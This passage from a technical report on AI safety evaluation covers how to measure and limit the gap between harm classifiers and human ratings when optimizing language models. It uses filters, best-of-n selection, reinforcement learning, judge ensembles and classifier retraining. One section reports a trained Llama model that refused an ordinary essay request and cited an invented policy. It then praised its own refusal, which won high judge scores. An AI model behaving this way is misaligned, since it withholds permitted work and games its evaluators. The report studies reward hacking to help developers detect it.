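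None of these studies optimized strongly enough to reach the point where best-of-n curves would be expected to turn. The illustrative reward-model curve from earlier peaked at 2.8 nats. Sparrow's best-of-8 has a KL of 1.2 nats, Anthropic's procedure had between 1.3 and 1.84, and the strictest data filter and the output filter together come to roughly 2. Ganguli and colleagues tried only 16 draws, so their results can't show whether more draws would have reduced harm further or increased it.

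In the study by Welbl and colleagues, human-judged toxicity kept falling as the data filters became stricter, up to a KL of about 1.5 nats. Only 0.6% of the documents had a toxicity score of at least 0.5, but the strictest filter removed 78% of all documents, so most of its KL came from discarding text that was probably harmless. A more precise filter might have achieved the same reduction at a much smaller KL, so the result is consistent with the earlier argument that a good filter can remove rare harm at a very small KL.

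The rise in false alarms among high-scoring outputs matches the prediction that a classifier over-flags once harm becomes rare. These ratings do not test the opposite prediction, that false accepts make up a growing share of the outputs a classifier passes. Testing it would take large human-labelled samples of passing outputs at several optimization strengths.

For reinforcement learning, the Anthropic and DeepMind comparisons cover finished chatbots, so each shows results at only one strength of optimization. Human ratings of harmlessness came closest to a turning point in the *Constitutional AI* experiment, where they declined late in training, though the change in the raters' instructions may partly explain the decline.

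## Measuring the gap and deciding where to stop

None of the human studies in the previous section labelled large samples of outputs that passed the classifier at several strengths of optimization. A developer who wants to know when to stop optimizing has to collect such labels for their own model. Each label costs money, so the choice of which outputs to label matters.

### Raising the strength in steps

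The developer starts with the base policy and raises one setting at a time: the threshold for a filter, n for best-of-n, or the number of training steps for reinforcement learning. Doubling n or halving the filter's acceptance rate is a convenient step, since each adds at most 0.7 nats of KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, evenly spaced checkpoints are a reasonable start, but the developer should keep some late ones because failures can appear suddenly.

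The developer should use the same prompts at every step, including ordinary requests, attacks, and harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as "How do I stab a balloon to make it pop?" *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) quotes that example from a public test of over-refusal and argues that researchers should always measure safety and over-refusal together. The developer should also report results for each group of prompts separately, because a pooled harm rate depends on how many attacks the test contains.

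Everything else about the system should stay fixed too. Beyer and colleagues ran one attack on Llama-3.1-8B with several reasonable setups. Its success rate ranged from 71% to 85% depending on the chat template, the filtering of special tokens and the numerical precision, and it fell to 47% when they left out the system prompt. A developer who changed one of these settings between two steps could easily mistake its effect for that of optimization.

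At each step, the developer plots three rates: the share of outputs the classifier flags, the share people judge harmful, and the share of harmless requests the system refuses. The classifier-human gap is the second rate minus the first. The refusal rate shows whether harm fell only because the system stopped answering.

Raters should see outputs from all steps in random order, without knowing which step produced them. If the work takes weeks, each batch should also include some base-policy outputs that people have already rated, so the developer notices if the raters' standards drift.

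Best-of-n doesn't need a new label for every prompt at each value of n. The developer can draw 16 outputs per prompt once and find the winner among the first one, two, four, eight and sixteen. Each time n doubles, there is a 50% chance that the winner stays the same, so the developer has to label an average of three outputs per prompt instead of five. Reinforcement learning needs new labels at each checkpoint because each checkpoint generates new outputs.

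### Which outputs to label

Harm is rare among the outputs a classifier passes, so labelling outputs purely at random wastes effort. Stratified sampling divides the outputs into groups, labels a different share of each, and weights the results by group size.

Suppose the system writes 10,000 outputs and the classifier flags 100. People rate all 100 and find 40 harmful. They also rate 1,000 of the 9,900 accepted outputs, chosen at random, and find 5 harmful. Each labelled accepted output represents 9.9 outputs, so the estimated number of harmful outputs is

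40 + 5 × 9.9 = 89.5.

Human-judged harm is therefore about 0.9%, compared with the classifier's 1%, so the gap is only −0.1 percentage points. The two rates are this close even though the classifier raised 60 false alarms and missed about 50 harmful outputs, more than half of all the harmful outputs.

The number of harmful accepted outputs is uncertain because it is estimated from five cases. The exact 95% interval for 5 in 1,000 runs from 0.16% to 1.16%, or between 16 and 115 harmful accepted outputs. The total harm rate is then between about 0.6% and 1.6%. More labels on flagged outputs would not narrow this range, since people have already rated all of them.

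The developer can make the estimate more precise by splitting the accepted outputs further. Suppose 900 of them scored just above the threshold and 4% of these are harmful, compared with 0.15% of the other 9,000. Taking about a third of the 1,000 labels from the smaller group would reduce the standard error by a quarter, as much as adding about 770 labels would. Welbl and colleagues oversampled high toxicity scores for a similar reason. The remaining labels should still go to outputs the classifier scored as very safe, because that is where its confident errors are.

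As optimization gets stronger, raters may find no harm in a sample. If the true harm rate is p, the chance of seeing no harm in N outputs is (1 − p)ᴺ. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/N, known as the rule of three. Finding no harm in 3,000 outputs therefore shows only that the rate is probably below 0.1%. A service that writes a million responses a day could still produce up to 1,000 harmful ones daily. Showing that the rate is probably below 0.01% would take 30,000 outputs with no harmful ones.

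### When another model can do the rating

A stand-in judge can rate far more outputs than people can, but its errors may change as the language model changes. Beyer and colleagues compared two popular safety judges on 5.3 million outputs. The judges differed by up to 25% on the success rates of particular attacks and by up to 24% across language models. Their disagreement varied even among four models derived from the same Mistral model, so a judge that worked on a model before optimization may not work as well on the optimized version.

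The usual way to correct a judge's harm rate needs its miss rate m and its false-alarm rate f:

true harm rate = (flagged rate − f) / (1 − m − f).

If a judge flags 2% of outputs, misses 20% of harmful ones and flags 1% of harmless ones, the true harm rate is about 1.3%. But if optimization has raised the miss rate to 60%, the same 2% means a true harm rate of about 2.6%. The developer therefore has to estimate both error rates from human labels on outputs from the current optimization step, rather than reuse rates measured on the base policy's outputs.

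*A Coin Flip for Safety* uses a simpler correction for attack success rates, multiplying the number of outputs the judge flags by the share of those that people call harmful (the judge's precision). This removes false alarms but doesn't add the harmful outputs the judge missed, so in the sampling example it would give 40 harmful outputs instead of about 90.

Beyer and colleagues recommend checking about 100 outputs by hand for every new attack or defense. That is enough to catch a judge that fails most of the time, but if only 0.5% of outputs are harmful ones that the judge missed, a random sample of 100 has a 61% chance of containing none of them.

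### How shared errors hide the gap

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, show how misleading a stand-in judge's scores can be when it shares the training judge's errors. Their experiments scored general quality, including harmlessness. They trained smaller judges to imitate the scores of a large gold judge, gpt-oss-120b, then used the smaller judges' scores as rewards for reinforcement learning.

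When the smaller judge answered without reasoning first, the gold score eventually fell while the reward kept rising, as in the earlier reward-model experiments. Both scores kept rising when the smaller judge had learned to reason from the gold judge's written reasoning, so those policies were not overoptimized by the usual test.

Reading the outputs revealed a problem that the scores did not show. When asked for an essay on habits that lead to success, a trained Llama model refused, cited an invented policy against writing essays, and praised its own refusal in a note. It used this strategy consistently in the 100 examples that Liu and colleagues inspected. They rewrote the gold judge's instructions several times to warn against this pattern, but the judge still gave high scores. On a creative-writing benchmark, GPT-4.1, which was not used in the training, preferred this model's answers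 to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time.

Ordinary accuracy tests did not predict this. A judge that answered without reasoning agreed with the gold judge at 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement, and the reasoning judge used to train the Llama model agreed at 0.86. The gold score during training might have been a warning sign, since it rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. Developers who see a similar sudden jump in any automatic score should have people read the outputs before training continues.

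Adding more judges and watching for disagreement doesn't solve the problem either, because the judges may all share an error. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that no analysis of the judges' scores alone can reveal such an error. If every judge overrates a response by the same amount, their scores are the same as if the response really were that good, so someone outside the group has to rate it to reveal the error.

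The most valuable human labels therefore come from a random sample of the outputs that both the classifier and the stand-in judge pass. The developer can use the judge to sort the other outputs and label most of those where it disagrees with the classifier, but those labels won't reveal errors that the two share.

Human labels are noisy too, and Afrin and Shihab show that noise in a single reference rating looks exactly like an error shared by all the judges. With two independent ratings of each output, the developer can subtract each rating from the judges' scores and calculate the covariance between the two sets of differences, which contains the judges' shared error but not the raters' noise. This works only if the raters err independently, which may not be the case if both follow the same vague instruction about sarcasm.

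A stand-in judge is acceptable for routine monitoring and for comparing steps that differ greatly, if people have checked its errors at those steps. Its scores should not be the only evidence that harm has fallen far enough, because at low harm rates the correction for its errors may be larger than the rate itself.

### A stopping rule

Before optimizing, the developer sets a target for human-judged harm and a limit on refusals of harmless requests. They then raise the optimization strength one step at a time and, regardless of the safety score, stop at the first step where the upper end of the 95% interval for human-judged harm is below the target.

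If harm is still above the target, the developer needs to know whether it is falling. Using the same prompts at each step makes a fall easier to detect. Suppose people rate one output for each of 2,000 prompts at two neighbouring steps. On 50 prompts both outputs are harmful, on 30 only the earlier one is, and on 12 only the later one is. The rate of harmful outputs has fallen from 4.0% to 3.1%. If the two steps had used different prompts, the standard error of the difference would be 0.59 percentage points, and the fall could easily be chance. With the same prompts, only the 42 where the rating changed contribute noise, so the standard error is 0.32 points and the fall is clear.

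When a comparison is inconclusive, the developer should collect more labels before increasing the optimization strength. If harm clearly rises, or refusals exceed the limit, they should return to the previous step. If two further steps bring no clear fall in harm, stronger optimization against this classifier is unlikely to help, and the developer should go back to the weakest setting that performed equally well.

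A single harm rate can also hide a change in severity. If a model produced twenty fewer insults but one more working recipe for a weapon, its harm rate would improve. The developer should set a separate limit for the most severe harms and treat even one confirmed case as a reason to stop and investigate.

When a developer chooses among many checkpoints, the chosen one may appear to meet the target only by chance. If ten checkpoints all have a true harm rate just above the target, each has up to a 2.5% chance of appearing to meet it, and the chance that at least one does is up to about 22%. The developer should confirm the chosen checkpoint with new prompts and new labels, and if it fails, shouldn't use those labels to choose another.

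### Less optimization and independent evaluation

If human-judged harm stops falling too early, the easiest fix is to optimize less. This limits the damage from the classifier's errors but doesn't correct them. In the reward-model experiments, a KL penalty did no better than stopping earlier, and Liu and colleagues also found that it did not prevent overoptimization. Under the budget rule from Aouad and colleagues, collecting more training data allows only slightly stronger optimization.

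Another remedy is to reserve an independent classifier for evaluation. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) give evidence in *Helping or Herding?* that independence matters. They trained policies with reinforcement learning and evaluated them with two larger models, only one of which had been trained on the same preference data as the reward models. The other model's scores showed more overoptimization, with quality falling as the policy moved away from the base model.

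The reserved classifier detects a problem but doesn't fix it, and it stays independent only if the developer rarely acts on its scores. A developer who tries fifty training runs and releases the model the classifier rates safest has optimized against it. The reserved classifier can also share errors with the training classifier even when the two were trained on different data, as GPT-4.1 did with the gold judge.

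### Ensembles

An ensemble scores each output with several models and combines the results. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* tested three ways of combining the scores of five reward models: taking the average, taking the lowest, and subtracting a penalty for disagreement from the average. A larger reward model provided the gold score. In best-of-n with up to 12,500 draws, the gold score did not decline when the researchers used the lowest score or the disagreement penalty, even after they mislabelled a quarter of the training data. On the mislabelled data, it did decline when they used the average.

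In reinforcement learning, the two cautious methods reduced overoptimization but needed a small KL penalty to prevent it completely. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered final quality.

Training several reward models takes a lot of compute. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) instead used one model with three separate output layers, and reached gold scores similar to those of a full ensemble. Sharing almost all of the network saves compute but makes the three outputs more likely to make the same errors.

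Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less optimistic conclusion using human preference data. They trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, varying only the random seeds. The models were almost equally accurate on ordinary data, but when two models with different pretraining seeds scored the same 16 outputs, they gave different outputs the top score more than half the time. An ensemble can average out these differences. In best-of-n selection, summaries picked using ensembles of models with different pretraining seeds beat the base policy's summaries 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for ensembles of models that differed only in their fine-tuning seeds and 85.3% for single models.

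The ensembles did not remove errors common to all their members, and in three cases every member gave high scores to outputs with the same flaw. Policies trained for helpfulness wrote about half their answers as lists, although only 8% of the answers in the preference data had this format. Summaries doubled in length when the reward measured general quality, and became short and vague when it measured factual accuracy.

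Afrin and Shihab give a formula for how much an ensemble can help. If J judges have equally variable errors with an average correlation of ρ, averaging them reduces the error variance as much as averaging

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Five judges with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.7 independent ones, and no number of such judges is worth more than two. For errors with normal tails, the score of the best of K outputs overstates its quality by at most √(2 ln K) times the standard deviation of the averaged error. With 16 draws, that limit is 2.4 standard deviations of one judge's error for a single judge, 1.8 for these five, and 1.1 for five independent judges.

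Using models from different companies doesn't guarantee independence. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a model to solve school mathematics problems, with the reward averaged over four evaluators from different model families. Accuracy improved at first and then declined while the reward kept rising. The ensemble could have been stronger, since one evaluator was the model being trained and the scores were averaged instead of being combined more cautiously.

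The evidence for combining harm classifiers is mixed at best. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found no clear correlation between human ratings and the average score of several safety judges on outputs that another judge had already flagged. A more cautious way to combine classifiers is to accept an output only if every classifier passes it. In the human-labelled data from Lee and colleagues, Llama Guard 3 also passed half of the harmful responses that the judge Jev confidently passed. Requiring both to pass a response would have cut the misses from 11% to 6%, compared with about 1% if their errors had been independent. The second classifier also adds its own false alarms.

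### Retraining the classifier on optimized outputs

Of these remedies, only retraining directly corrects the errors a policy has learned to exploit, but the result depends on which outputs people label. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) explains that the base policy's outputs are a poor choice because they contain few of the rare errors that optimization will later find. Retraining on them therefore leaves most of those errors in place.

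Suppose that, in their simplified model, 100 bad outputs together make up 0.1% of what the base policy writes. The classifier overrates them all, and each label corrects only the output it belongs to. Even with 71,000 labels on base-policy outputs, the theorem implies that strong optimization would very probably still produce bad outputs at least 11% of the time. But about 1,500 labels on well-chosen outputs would very probably correct all 100 errors. A real classifier generalizes from one output to similar ones, so it should need fewer labels in both cases.

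To choose these outputs, Dandapanthula and colleagues first optimize a model against the uncorrected classifier. They then sample from this model and are more likely to keep outputs it rarely writes. The sample therefore includes both the errors the model already exploits and outputs that a corrected classifier might favour instead. After people label the sample, the researchers correct the classifier and restart optimization from the base policy. They call this method envelope sampling.

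In tests on clinical note writing and sycophancy, correcting the judge with labels from the base policy did not stop overoptimization, while labels from envelope sampling reduced it. Neither test involved a harm classifier. The theory also assumes the judge is already fairly close to human judgement, which a developer usually can't verify.

A developer can apply the main idea without the full method by labelling outputs from an optimized policy and adding them to the classifier's original training data. Repeating this helped Anthropic's models, as described earlier, but every round requires new labels and another training run. The developer also needs a separate set of labels to measure the result, because a classifier will look unusually accurate on examples it was trained on.

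Retraining is most useful when raters can see a pattern in the false accepts, such as harmful answers in mixed languages. When the errors are few and unrelated, weaker optimization is likely to be a better use of the budget.

### Choosing between a filter, best-of-16 and reinforcement learning

A hypothetical developer has a chatbot with 8 billion parameters that writes 12 million responses a year. People judge 2% of the responses harmful, and the developer wants to bring this below 0.5% while refusing no more than 1% of harmless requests. The budget is 5,000 extra hours on A100 graphics processors and 6,000 human labels. The available classifier misses 10% of harmful responses and flags 3% of harmless ones.

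Published experiments allow rough estimates of computing time. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, generating and scoring 12.5 million answers from a 1.4-billion-parameter model took about 700 A100-hours. If computing time grows in proportion to model size, a year of responses from the larger chatbot would take about 3,800 A100-hours. Liu and colleagues trained policies of similar size for 120 hours on 32 A100s, also about 3,800 A100-hours, and used another 32 processors to run their reasoning judges.

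| | Filter with one redraw | Best-of-16 by safety score | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses | 0.2–0.4% | up to 3.2% | unknown until measured |
| Extra A100-hours in the first year | about 200 | about 58,000 | about 3,800 |
| Human labels for a reliable check | 4,000 | 4,000 for each n | 20,000 for five checkpoints |

The range for the filter depends on where the harm comes from. If every prompt has a 2% chance of a harmful response, about 0.2% of the responses users see will be harmful. If all the harm comes from 2% of prompts on which the model always complies, the rate is 0.38%, because each redraw produces another harmful response that may pass the filter. The redraw could reduce refusals of harmless requests from 3%, which is over the limit, to about 0.1%, though some harmless requests will trigger a false alarm both times.

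Best-of-16 far exceeds the budget. It could also increase harm, because false accepts make up 0.2% of the base policy's outputs and selection could raise their share to 3.2% if they outscore all other outputs. A single reinforcement-learning run fits the computing budget, but the developer wouldn't have the resources to measure its checkpoints well enough to know when to stop.

The developer should therefore choose the filter. They can use 2,000 labels to estimate the classifier's error rates and set the threshold, then 4,000 for a final test with new prompts. If people find 8 harmful responses among the 4,000, the harm rate is 0.2%, with a 95% interval from 0.09% to 0.39%, and the filter meets the target. If they find 12, the upper end of the interval is 0.52%, so the developer would have to adjust the filter and pay for another test.

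The choice would be different for a chatbot that mostly receives attacks and responds harmfully to 60% of them. The same classifier would leave 13% of accepted responses harmful, so the language model would have to improve. If reinforcement learning brought its harm rate down to 4%, the filter could reduce it further to about 0.4%, provided the classifier still missed only 10% of harmful responses. Training against that classifier would probably raise its miss rate, so the developer should use a different one as the reward. The developer would also need a rating budget several times larger to check that the filter still worked on the trained model's outputs.
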